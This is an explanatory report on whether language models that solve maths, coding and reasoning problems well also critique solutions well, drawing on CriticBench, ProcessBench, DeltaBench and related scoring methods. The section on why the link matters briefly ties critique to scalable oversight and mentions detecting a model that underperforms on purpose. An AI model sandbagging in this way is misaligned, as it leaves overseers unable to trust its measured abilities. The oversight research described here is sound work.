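# Correlation between critique ability and problem-solving ability across language models

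## What do critique ability and problem-solving ability mean, and how is each measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can act as solvers, which answer problems in mathematics, programming and science, or as critics, which look for mistakes in answers written by a person or another model. (Papers also use "generator" for the solver, and "verifier" or "judge" for the critic.) The same model can take either role. Problem-solving ability is the share of problems a model answers correctly when working alone. Critique ability is how well it finds errors in the solutions it receives. In most comparisons so far, better solvers have also tended to be better critics, but how strong the correlation appears depends a good deal on the measures used.

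### One problem, seen by a solver and by a critic

A worked example comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote this solution, here in shortened form, with steps counted from 0:

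- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong because it drops a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the sign changes the result, since cos 208° is about −0.88 while cos 28° is about +0.88. The algebra in step 3 is valid, but it starts from the false result of step 2. ProcessBench labels only the earliest error because of cases like this, where it is hard to say whether a valid deduction from a false line counts as right or wrong.

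A solver sees only the problem. A successful solver would reduce 568° to 208°, use cos(360° − θ) = cos θ, and answer 152. Graders compare the final number with the answer key and usually ignore the steps.

A critic is given the problem and the five steps, and it can respond in three ways. It can give a verdict on whether the solution is correct, which here should be "incorrect". It can give an error location, the number of the earliest wrong step, which is 2. Or it can write a correction, a new solution that should end at 152. Locating the error is more demanding than giving a verdict, because a critic that wrongly objected to the subtraction in step 1 would still get the verdict right but would get the location wrong. In a critique of this item that Zheng and colleagues print, the model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the suspect identity at 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and answered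 2 without working out that n is 152. So a critic can sometimes get full marks for error location without solving the problem, but it must solve the problem to get full marks for correction.

It also matters whose solution the critic reads. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates self-critique, in which a model checks its own solutions, from cross-critique, in which it checks another model's, as when QwQ checks Qwen2-7B's trigonometry. In self-critique, the critic has the same gaps in knowledge as the solver, and each model checks a different set of solutions, so scores are harder to compare between models.

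### Why the link matters

People who want AI systems to check other AI systems would like strong critics that are not also stronger general problem solvers. This is part of scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as the work of aligning models smarter than people. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, argues in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that off-the-shelf chatbots will not be superhuman overseers until general AI is superhuman too, "which is too late". He wants to separate the two at least partly, so that the ability to oversee can improve without waiting for, or causing, a rise in general ability. Groups outside the leading laboratories could then do serious oversight work without racing to build the most capable model. As evidence that this is possible, he cites a small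 specialised model, built on Llama-8B, that beat the much larger GPT-4 at describing what individual neurons in a network respond to. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training a far broader assistant, which would answer questions such as whether a model underperforms on purpose. Finding the wrong line in a trigonometry exercise is a narrow proxy for this kind of oversight, but researchers can score it.

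### Scoring a critic

A solver's score is the percentage of problems it answers correctly. The same measure is misleading for critics, because on a set of 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions, a critic that accepts every solution without reading any gets 50% of its verdicts right.

Some real models come close to this. On the ProcessBench items from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed all 193 sound solutions and located the error in 7.7% of the 207 flawed ones. Its raw accuracy works out at 52%. Its ProcessBench score was 14.3, because Zheng and colleagues use a different formula. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions it passes as error-free. The score is their harmonic mean:

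F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. If either input is 0, the score is 0, so the critic that accepts every solution scores 0. Rejecting too many sound solutions is penalized just as heavily. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the error in 44.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but accepted only 6.2% of the sound ones, so it scored 10.9, where an ordinary average would have given it 25.3.

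"Sound" here means that every step is correct, which is a stricter standard than a correct final answer. The experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that had correct final answers to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench.

The location must also match exactly, so a good critique can be scored as a miss. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, describe a ProcessBench item on which GPT-4 identified the mistake that experts had marked at step 2 but placed it at step 3, which is the same line if one counts from 1 instead of 0. Such slips may partly explain why GPT-4 located only 4.7% of the GSM8K errors in their experiment, while Zheng and colleagues measured 70.0% for the related model GPT-4o.

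CriticBench, an earlier benchmark by Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, scores verdicts alone, on about 3,800 responses to mathematical, commonsense, symbolic, coding and algorithmic tasks. Its measure also goes by the name F1, but it is a different quantity. Precision is the share of the solutions flagged as wrong that really are wrong. Recall is the share of the really wrong solutions that the critic flags. Then:

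F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critic that accepts every response has a recall of 0 and again scores 0. A critic that rejects every response gets an F1 of about 68 on CriticBench, because 51.63% of the responses there are wrong, giving it a precision of 0.5163 and a recall of 1. Random guessing gives 50.80, the baseline that Lin and colleagues report. Rejecting every response would score 0 on ProcessBench, because b would be 0. Interpreting a CriticBench score in the sixties as skill therefore requires checking how often the critic says "wrong".

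Larger studies of models as verifiers often report both the true positive rate, which is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Here "positive" means accepted as correct, the reverse of CriticBench's usage, so CriticBench's recall is a true negative rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of practical usefulness called the verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the solutions a critic accepts minus the solver's accuracy without the critic. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the critic accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 20 of the 40 incorrect ones. Of the 74 accepted solutions, 54 (73%) are correct, so the gain is 13 percentage points. A critic that accepts everything has a gain of 0. The gain also depends on the solver.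 If the solver is already right 95% of the time, even a perfect critic can add at most 5 points.

Tang and colleagues also object to scoring critiques by their verdicts, because a poor critique can still reach the right verdict. When human evaluators read critiques written for CriticBench, 81.3% of the critiques reached the right verdict, but 26.0% of the whole sample had a right verdict and low quality. RealCritic therefore has the model critique a solution and then rewrite it. The correction score is the share of rewritten solutions with the right final answer. About half of the given solutions in its cross-critique sets are wrong, so a model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%. In self-critique, the natural baseline is the model's own accuracy before any critique.

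The drawback of this method is that it also partly measures problem-solving. A model could skip the critique, solve the problem from scratch and still get credit. Tang and colleagues tuned their prompt and added a check to discourage this, but even a model that does critique the solution in the cosine example has to reach 152. The scoring therefore creates some of any correlation between solving and correction.

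*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger solvers make errors that are harder for critics to spot. A critique score on any of these measures therefore depends on the solutions being judged as well as the critic, and the same model's score can vary from one set of solutions to another.

### Correlation, confidence intervals and residuals

Suppose researchers test five models in both roles. The numbers below are invented.

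| Model | Solving score | Critique score | Critique score predicted by the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 28.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 41.5 | −6.5 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 48.0 | +12.0 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 54.5 | −9.5 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 67.5 | +2.5 |

Pearson r is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To compute it, take each model's distance from the average solving score (x − x̄) and its distance from the average critique score (y − ȳ), multiply the two, and add up the products. Then divide by a term that removes the units:

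r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

For the five models, r is 1300 / √(2000 × 1130), or 0.86. An r of 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean that there is no straight-line trend. Squaring r gives about 0.75, so the line accounts for about 75% of the variance in the critique scores. r does not measure how high the scores are. If every critique score in the table dropped by 20 points, r would still be 0.86, even though all five models would be much worse critics.

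Five models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value 95% of the time. For r = 0.86 and five models, the standard calculation gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.99, which includes zero. With twenty models and the same r, the interval would run from 0.68 to 0.95. Even that interval is probably too narrow for language models, because the calculation treats them as independent draws even when several are different sizes of the same model family.

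A residual is a model's critique score minus the score that the fitted line predicts from its problem-solving score. Model C solves fewer problems than model D but scores 15 points higher on critique, and its residual is +12. People looking for decoupling between the two abilities check residuals first, because a model far above the line critiques better than its problem-solving score predicts.

In a similar real case, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 25 mechanics problems to solve and another 30 that they had made physically impossible. GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28 of the impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the two scores (Pearson r computed on the models' rankings instead of their scores) was still 0.70. The flaws were in the problems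 rather than in anyone's solution, so the ability to reject them is related to critique ability but not quite the same.

A single residual proves little, because some of a model's distance from the line can come from luck and some from the wording of the answer form. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, then 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Opus 4.8 went from 9 rejections to 30 when Yang and Wang changed the answer form to offer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and to ask for the type of defect.

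### Three kinds of comparison

Claims that solving and critiquing "go together" can rest on three quite different kinds of study.

In a comparison across models, each model gets one solving score and one critique score, as in the invented table, and researchers check whether the models that solve more also critique better. Lu and colleagues do this with 21 models as both solvers and critics. These models differ in size, training data and much else, though, and any of those differences could raise both scores.

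A comparison across problems holds the model fixed and tests whether it is a better critic on the problems it can solve. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the 400 GSM8K items in ProcessBench. GPT-4 assessed 48.6% of the given solutions correctly where it had solved the problem itself and 6.6% where it had not, a difference of 42.0 points (95% confidence interval 35.1 to 48.9). Differences between models cannot explain this gap, but the difficulty of the problems can, since a hard problem may be hard both to solve and to check. The gap could also appear without any real checking. GPT-4 passed 91.2% of sound solutions and located almost none of the errors, so it was right mainly when the given solution was sound, and the problems it failed are probably also the ones on which other models wrote flawed solutions. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because GPT-4 failed only about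 20 of the 400 problems per run, and Zhang and colleagues pooled three runs over the same problems.

Studies of a single model sometimes ask whether checking is easier than solving, but the answer does not show whether the two abilities correlate across models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On most problems, the share of steps they graded correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. A model could match its solving score without checking anything, because if it approved all its own steps, it would agree with the human graders on exactly the steps that were right.

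A before-and-after comparison trains one model on one skill and measures the effect. Only this kind of study intervenes on anything, so it bears most directly on decoupling, provided that researchers measure both skills before and after training, which they often don't. For example, Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to act as a critic, and it averaged 19.9 on ProcessBench. They then trained the same model on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements of solution steps, and the score rose to 56.5. The trained version is a process reward model, in which the layer that produces words has been replaced with one that outputs a right-or-wrong score for each step. In that form it can no longer write out an answer to a problem, so there is no solving score to compare with the 56.5.

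## Do better solvers judge answers better on CriticBench?

Models that solve problems better also tend to judge answers better on CriticBench. Across the 15 general-purpose models that Lin and colleagues tested on both tasks, solving and critique scores correlate at about 0.80. The correlation drops to 0.67 without GPT-4, varies a lot between kinds of task, and depends on how the researchers prompted the critics. All 15 models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

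### Earlier work on model size

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), Luo, Lin and colleagues had already studied how critique ability changes with model size. Their benchmark was also called CriticBench, but the name here always means the later one by Lin and colleagues. The earlier benchmark contained 3,234 responses that Google's PaLM-2 models had written to grade-school maths problems, Python programming tasks and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Exactly half of the responses were correct, so chance accuracy was 50%.

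Luo and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. In one maths problem, Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. PaLM-2-L, the largest model in the series, counted the price of both packs and arrived at 75 cents a razor instead of 25. When it answered the question many times, the right answer came up almost as often as the most common wrong one (a ratio of 0.93). Most of the maths and TruthfulQA items came from this middle range of difficulty, and the wrong responses were those most convincing to the models.

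On these items, every model of medium size or smaller performed at about chance level. Only PaLM-2-L did clearly better on maths and TruthfulQA, but it scored just 54.14% on code. Luo and colleagues concluded that critique ability emerges only in large models. The choice of items probably exaggerates the difference between small and large models, since the benchmark left out cruder errors that a small model might well catch.

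Self-critique fared worse still. On maths, larger PaLM-2 models were better at checking their own answers, but on TruthfulQA models of every size stayed near chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors in maths are often slips, which a second look can catch, while errors on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs that the model still holds when it checks. (PaLM-2-L did notice, on checking its razor solution, that the second pack was free.)

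They also compared problems with one another before filtering them by difficulty, and found that critique accuracy was lower on questions where the model's own sampled answers disagreed more. So questions that are hard to answer also tend to be hard to judge, but comparing problems doesn't establish that models that solve more of them also critique better.

### How CriticBench compares the two skills

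Lin and colleagues measured both skills in each model. They drew the questions for their five domains from 15 existing datasets. The symbolic questions include working out dates, and the algorithmic ones include counting objects in a list. Eight models from the GPT, Llama-2 and Vicuna families wrote the responses.

To label the responses, the researchers first compared each final answer with the answer key, then had GPT-4 check it, and settled disagreements by hand. This caught some answers that matched the key by luck. In one problem, one machine makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and another makes one every 9 minutes, and the solver must find how long they take to make 10 between them. The correct answer is 36 minutes, option C. One response worked out 120 minutes and then wrote "C) 120". The letter matched the answer key, but GPT-4 and the human reviewer both rejected the answer, so its final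 label was "wrong".

Seventeen models then took the test. Fifteen were general-purpose models, which answered the questions and then judged the fixed set of responses. The other two, Auto-J and UltraCM, were trained specifically as critics and have no solving scores in the results, so they can't be included in the correlation.

Every critic judged the same responses, so none had an easier set than another, but two sources of unfairness remain. Some critics judged responses that they or closely related models had written, while Phi-2 and the Mistral models judged only responses from other models. GPT-4 also helped set the labels used to score it, which may have raised its critique score a little. Because the score covers only the verdict, Tang and colleagues' objection that a poor critique can end in the right verdict applies to all of the results.

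### The correlation across 15 models

Lin and colleagues report a positive linear relationship between solving and critique, with scores for the two skills rising at nearly the same rate even though training concentrates on solving. They drew fitted lines but gave no correlation coefficient in their text. The coefficients below were calculated for this report from their published scores. The intervals are probably too narrow because many of the models are related.

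| Models | How the critics were prompted | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | With worked examples | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.93 |
| 14, without GPT-4 | With worked examples | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| 14, without Phi-2 | With worked examples | 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| 10 instruction-following models | No examples, reasoning before the verdict | 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.94 |
| The same 10 | No examples, verdict only | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |

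Across all 15 models, r is 0.80, so the fitted line accounts for about 63% of the variance in critique scores. Its slope of 0.92 fits the claim about similar rates, but a slope near 1 has no special meaning here because solving is scored as a percentage of right answers and critique as an F1 score.

GPT-4 has a large influence on the correlation. It solved 74.3% of the questions and scored 86.0 as a critic, while no other model solved more than 62.7% or scored above 64.0. A single model so far ahead on both measures can raise the correlation. Without GPT-4, there still seems to be a link, but it could be anywhere from weak to strong.

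The prompt matters about as much as the choice of models. Five of the ten models with scores for all three prompts did better when asked for a bare verdict without examples, although Lin and colleagues say that worked examples are always the better choice. For GPT-3.5 the difference was 10 points. Across the ten models, critique scores obtained with examples correlate at only 0.61 with those from bare verdicts, which is no higher than the correlation between bare-verdict scores and solving. The correlation between critique and solving can hardly be very high when two measurements of critique ability agree so loosely.

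Solving and correction correlate at 0.87 in Lin and colleagues' scores, and at 0.88 without GPT-4. The points therefore lie at least as close to a line as those for critique, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that correction follows solving less closely and that the linear correlation is "not prominent". The line for correction is less steep, however. Ten extra points of solving go with only about 5 extra points of correction, or about 3 without GPT-4.

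The slope is flat because 48.37% of the original responses were already right. Weak models could get that score by changing nothing, an option they didn't have when solving from scratch. Eleven of the 15 models still scored lower, because they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. In a separate test, the researchers had each model rewrite only the wrong responses, and knowing that an answer was wrong didn't help much if the model couldn't find the right one. GPT-4 corrected 51% of these responses, GPT-3.5 25% and the base Llama-2-7b 5%.

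### Phi-2 and the critics that seldom object

The clearest exception is Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. It solved 45.2% of the questions, close to Mistral-7b's 47.4%, but scored 25.8 as a critic, compared with Mistral-7b's 55.7. On the mathematics questions alone, their solving scores differed by less than half a point and their critique scores by more than 32 points. Phi-2's overall critique score is about 23 points below the fitted line, the largest residual among the 15 models.

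Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training may explain why it is a fair solver but a poor critic. Microsoft trained the Phi models on selected web pages, textbooks and synthetic exercises, which may have built up reasoning and knowledge without much practice at judging. If so, Phi-2 would be a natural case of decoupling in the less useful direction, where a model learns to solve problems without learning to judge answers as well.

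But the score could also be low because Phi-2 rarely labeled a response wrong. Its 25.8 is far below the score for random guessing, and a critic could match it by rejecting a random 17% of the responses. Unless Phi-2's rejections were less accurate than random ones, it rejected at most 17% of the responses, although 51.63% were wrong. It may have had some ability to tell good solutions from bad but a strong tendency to approve both.

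Vicuna-13b shows how much this habit can matter. When asked only for a verdict, it rejected 22.04% of the responses and scored 41.0. When also asked for an analysis, it rejected only 4.8% and scored 11.8. These figures imply that about 69% of its rejections were correct in the first case and 70% in the second, both well above the 52% expected from rejecting at random. Its score fell because it rejected far fewer responses, and even if every rejection in the second case had been correct, it would have scored only 17.

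A critic that rejects every answer gets a high score, about 68. With worked examples, only GPT-4 beat that. In the bare-verdict test, Llama-2-7b chat scored 60.5 and Vicuna-7b scored 6.5, although they solved similar shares of the questions (34.2% and 32.0%). This 54-point gap more likely comes from how readily they say "wrong" than from how well they check answers. Each model's true positive and true negative rates would settle the question, but the published results give only F1.

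So a large residual on CriticBench is weak evidence that a model has one skill without the other. Score changes after fine-tuning for conversation are also weak evidence of this. The chat version of Llama-2-70b scored 4 points lower at solving than the base model and 7 points higher at critique. Mixtral-8×7b's solving score rose by less than 2 points after fine-tuning, while its critique score fell by 10. Either change in critique score could come from a change in checking skill or in willingness to object.

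### Differences between kinds of task

Lin and colleagues found that models were better at critiquing than solving in mathematics and coding, but worse on algorithmic tasks. They attribute this to the kind of attention each task needs. In one algorithmic item, the model must repeat "all cars eat gas" four times and, on the odd repetitions, leave out the words that start with vowels. The task is easy to understand, but a critic has to check every word. They think a code solution's correctness depends on its overall logic, which is easier for models to judge.

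The comparison has a flaw because the F1 score of a coin flip rises with the share of wrong responses, which differs widely between domains. The first five columns of numbers below come from the paper or follow directly from its figures. The correlations are again new calculations.

| Domain | Responses | Share wrong | Average solving score | Average critique score | Coin-flip critique score | r |
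|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,304 | 66.5% | 35.1 | 48.3 | 57.1 | 0.82 |
| Coding | 464 | 62.9% | 37.9 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 0.61 |
| Commonsense | 1,129 | 44.0% | 49.1 | 54.1 | 46.8 | 0.47 |
| Symbolic | 646 | 34.5% | 70.1 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 0.69 |
| Algorithmic | 282 | 34.0% | 65.3 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 0.45 |

In mathematics, the average critique score is 13 points above the average solving score but 9 points below what a coin flip would score. The pattern in coding is similar. Lin and colleagues count symbolic reasoning among the weak areas for critique, but the average critic beats a coin flip by more there than in any other domain. Only their finding that critics do badly on algorithmic tasks holds against both solving scores and the coin-flip baseline. Several critics scored under 10 on those tasks, which again suggests that they approved nearly everything.

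A correlation within one domain avoids this problem, since all the critics face the same mix of right and wrong responses. The correlation is strongest in mathematics, where r is 0.82, or 0.72 without GPT-4. For commonsense and algorithmic tasks, the intervals include zero. The commonsense correlation comes almost entirely from GPT-4, the best at both skills, and Phi-2, the worst critic and nearly the worst solver. Among the other 13 models, r is −0.08. Compared with Mistral-7b, for example, the much larger GPT-3.5 solved fewer commonsense questions and judged them less well, while Mixtral's instruction-tuned version solved more but scored 16 points lower as a critic.

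The commonsense labels may be noisier, since it is more debatable whether a commonsense answer is acceptable. Solving and judging may also have less in common when the task is to recall facts. With 13 models, most of them related, we can't tell whether either explanation is right. Either way, the figure of 0.80 for the whole benchmark doesn't necessarily hold for every subject, and most of the evidence for a strong link comes from mathematics.

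### Questions a model can judge but not solve

Even with a high correlation across models, each model could still solve one set of questions and judge a different set correctly. Lin and colleagues therefore sorted individual questions by whether a model solved them, judged the given response correctly and corrected it. For every model they checked, only the judgment was right on a good share of the questions. Models also misjudged some responses even though they solved the question and corrected the response. The researchers found this counterintuitive, since a person who can work out the answer can usually tell whether someone else's is right. Larger models were more consistent and failed at all three tasks on fewer questions.

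They may be right that the first group is a sign that models have knowledge they can't express when solving, but guessing would also produce this group, because a verdict has only two possible values, while an answer to a maths problem can be almost anything. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 questions and flips a coin for its verdicts. Both of the puzzling groups would still appear, since on average it would judge correctly on 30 of the 60 questions it can't solve and misjudge 20 of the 40 it can.

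To show that it can check answers to problems it failed to solve, a model would have to beat chance on those problems specifically, with right and wrong responses counted separately. The trend toward consistency in larger models is also hard to interpret, because overlap grows whenever all three success rates rise, even if the rates are unrelated.

### Which models judge which others well

Lin and colleagues also broke down the critique scores by which of the eight models had written the response. Strong models were better critics than weak ones, whichever model's responses they were judging. Responses by weak models were easier to judge, possibly because their errors were more obvious. Luo and colleagues had seen the same pattern among PaLM-2 models of different sizes, where the larger models were generally good at critiquing the smaller ones.

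Some of the apparent ease comes from the scoring. If the share of errors in each model's responses matched its solving score, random guessing would get an F1 of about 58 on Llama-2-7b's responses and about 34 on GPT-4's, only because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. Luo and colleagues' main test doesn't have this weakness because half of its responses were wrong by design.

More surprisingly, some weak critics nearly matched or even exceeded a stronger model's score at judging that model's own responses. The share of errors can't explain this, because both critics judged the same responses. A strong model may miss its own errors because the beliefs that produced them are still there when it checks, as Luo and colleagues proposed for TruthfulQA. It may also be less likely to reject work that resembles what it would have written. If either explanation is right, solving and critique should correlate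 less strongly in self-critique than in cross-critique, and an overall score that mixes the two will somewhat obscure the correlation.

### Later tests of the same question

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *CriticEval* with a broader set of critiques. They tested 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, summarizing and general chat as well as maths and code. The models rated responses, compared pairs of them, wrote critiques and made corrections, instead of giving a single right-or-wrong verdict. Human experts reviewed or wrote the reference judgements.

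In CriticEval, critique scores rose with model size within each family. On the overall score for parts with an objective answer, the Llama-2 chat models got 34.9, 44.5 and 48.5 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen chat models got 34.9, 41.6 and 58.5 at 7, 14 and 72 billion. Lan and colleagues infer that critique ability "highly correlates with their capability". However, they did not measure how well the models solved the same tasks unaided, and size is a poor substitute for that measurement across families. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 50.9, more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. CriticEval therefore supports the direction of the trend in CriticBench but adds little evidence about its strength.

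The effect of prompting differs between the two benchmarks. On CriticEval, worked examples made critics worse. With five examples, InternLM2-20B's agreement with human ratings fell from 69.9 to 61.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and a small Llama-3 model's fell from 61.3 to 50.1. The tasks and scoring differ, so this doesn't refute the CriticBench results, but it is another reason not to treat a model's score with one prompt as its true critique ability.

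Later papers also used CriticBench to rank critics. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 78.75 for GPT-4 and an average of 55.58 for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4's score is the same as in the original results without worked examples. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) used both CriticBench and CriticEval to test newly trained critics. But these papers compare critique ability, and the evidence from CriticBench on how that ability relates to problem-solving still seems to rest on the original 15 models.

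## Do better solvers locate errors better on ProcessBench?

Better solvers seem to locate errors better, but ProcessBench alone can't prove it. Larger models and models trained to reason at length located errors better than smaller models and those without that training. However, Zheng and colleagues published no solving scores for these models, so calculating a correlation requires scores from elsewhere. Some newer benchmarks score the same models on both skills and show a positive but loose correlation, though on one of them it almost disappears among the strongest models.

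### The solutions and their labels

The problems come from GSM8K and three harder sets of competition and olympiad mathematics (MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters wrote the solutions. Some models wrote many short lines and others a few dense paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide every solution into steps of similar scope. They then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for the experts to label.

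Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had given the same answer. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many of the subtlest errors, which would best separate an excellent critic from a good one.

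The experts only had to find errors, but they told the researchers that they hesitated over their labels when they were unsure how to solve the problem. The researchers gave them reference solutions to make the work easier. People's ability to find errors, like models', seems to depend partly on their ability to solve the problem.

Step labels matter more as problems get harder. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Labels based only on final answers would have penalised critics for finding these errors.

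### Scores by size and type of model

Zheng and colleagues used ordinary models as critics, prompting them to name the first wrong step. They sampled eight answers from each open model and used the most common one, but took only one answer each from GPT-4o and o1-mini. The first column of numbers below gives the average score across all four problem sets, and the other two give the separate accuracies on MATH.

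| Critic | ProcessBench score | MATH errors located (%) | Sound MATH solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 41.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.7 | 35.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 30.8 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.2 | 38.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3 | 36.7 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 46.3 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.5 | 36.0 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.7 | 3.4 | 98.3 |
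| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.1 | 44.9 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 54.4 | 76.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 83.5 | 95.1 |

ProcessBench scores mostly rise with model size within a family, and larger models in a family are usually better solvers too. The two reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering, did best. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 22 points higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16 points higher than QwQ. We would expect these results if better solvers tend to be better at locating errors.

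The separate accuracies make the size trend harder to interpret. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, the share of MATH errors located rose by about 16 points, but the share of sound solutions accepted rose by 48, so the larger model improved mostly by rejecting fewer sound solutions. Llama-3.1-8B located more MATH errors than the 70-billion-parameter version, probably because it objected to almost everything. Many errors in MATH solutions occur in the first few steps, so a model that always objects to an early step will often pick the right one.

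Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has a similarly low score for the opposite reason. It accepted almost every solution on both MATH and GSM8K. Neither score is a good measure of how well these models can check a line of algebra.

### General and specialized Qwen models

The best evidence in ProcessBench against a close link between solving problems and locating errors comes from Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Alibaba trained it specifically for mathematics, so it should solve these problems at least as well as the general Qwen2.5-72B, but it scored almost 16 points lower as a critic.

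A difference in how readily the models reject solutions can't explain this gap. On GSM8K, both models accepted 96.9% of the error-free solutions, but the general model located 62.8% of the errors and the mathematics model 49.8%. Their acceptance rates were also similar on MATH, where the general model again located more of the errors, by about 10 points. The gap is also unlikely to come from models judging their own solutions. Each model wrote some of the solutions, but on OlympiadBench they wrote similar numbers and the gap was still 22 points.

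Training to solve problems may have made the mathematics model less able to follow an unusual instruction such as "name the first bad paragraph". Zheng and colleagues did need different sampling settings to get normal output from the Qwen2.5-Math models. But a model that often ignored the instruction would presumably also have failed on the error-free solutions, unless it reported no error by default.

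However, specialization didn't have a consistent effect. The programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B beat the general 32-billion-parameter model by 7 points at checking mathematics, but the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Coder models did much worse than their general counterparts.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also beat the 32-billion one, 52.2 to 49.3, but this exception is less convincing. On MATH, the larger model's rate of accepting correct solutions was 8 points higher, and its rate of locating errors was 2 points lower. The harmonic mean of the two rates is about the same for both models, but an ordinary average would favor the larger model by about 3 points.

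Zheng and colleagues' comparison of the best open and proprietary models suggests a looser link between solving and critique. They observe that open models were catching up at solving problems, but that QwQ was still far behind o1-mini as a critic. They give no solving figures for this comparison either.

### Why reasoning models did badly on DeltaBench

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long chains of thought generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems. The critic must identify every section that contains an error. Its F1 score on each chain is based on precision and recall, as on CriticBench, but counted over sections. The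 final score is the average over all chains.

GPT-4-turbo, an older model without this kind of reasoning training, came first with 40.8. GPT-4o scored 30.9, DeepSeek-R1 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0. The ProcessBench winner, o1-mini, scored 19.9, barely beating Qwen2.5-7B. Scores still rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 3.8 at half a billion parameters to 26.7 at 32 billion, about the same as o1-preview.

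Across the seven models scored on both ProcessBench and DeltaBench, the correlation between the two scores is about zero, or 0.52 without o1-mini. When only DeltaBench's mathematics problems are counted, the correlation is still just 0.26. The two tests seem to measure the same skill but can rank critics quite differently, so neither can be expected to correlate closely with problem-solving ability in general.

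One difference is that ProcessBench requires only the first error. He and colleagues also measured how often some models found the first error, and DeepSeek-R1 still did so in only 29.9% of the chains, against 36.9% for GPT-4o and 57.0% for GPT-4-turbo. So the requirement to find every error isn't the main cause.

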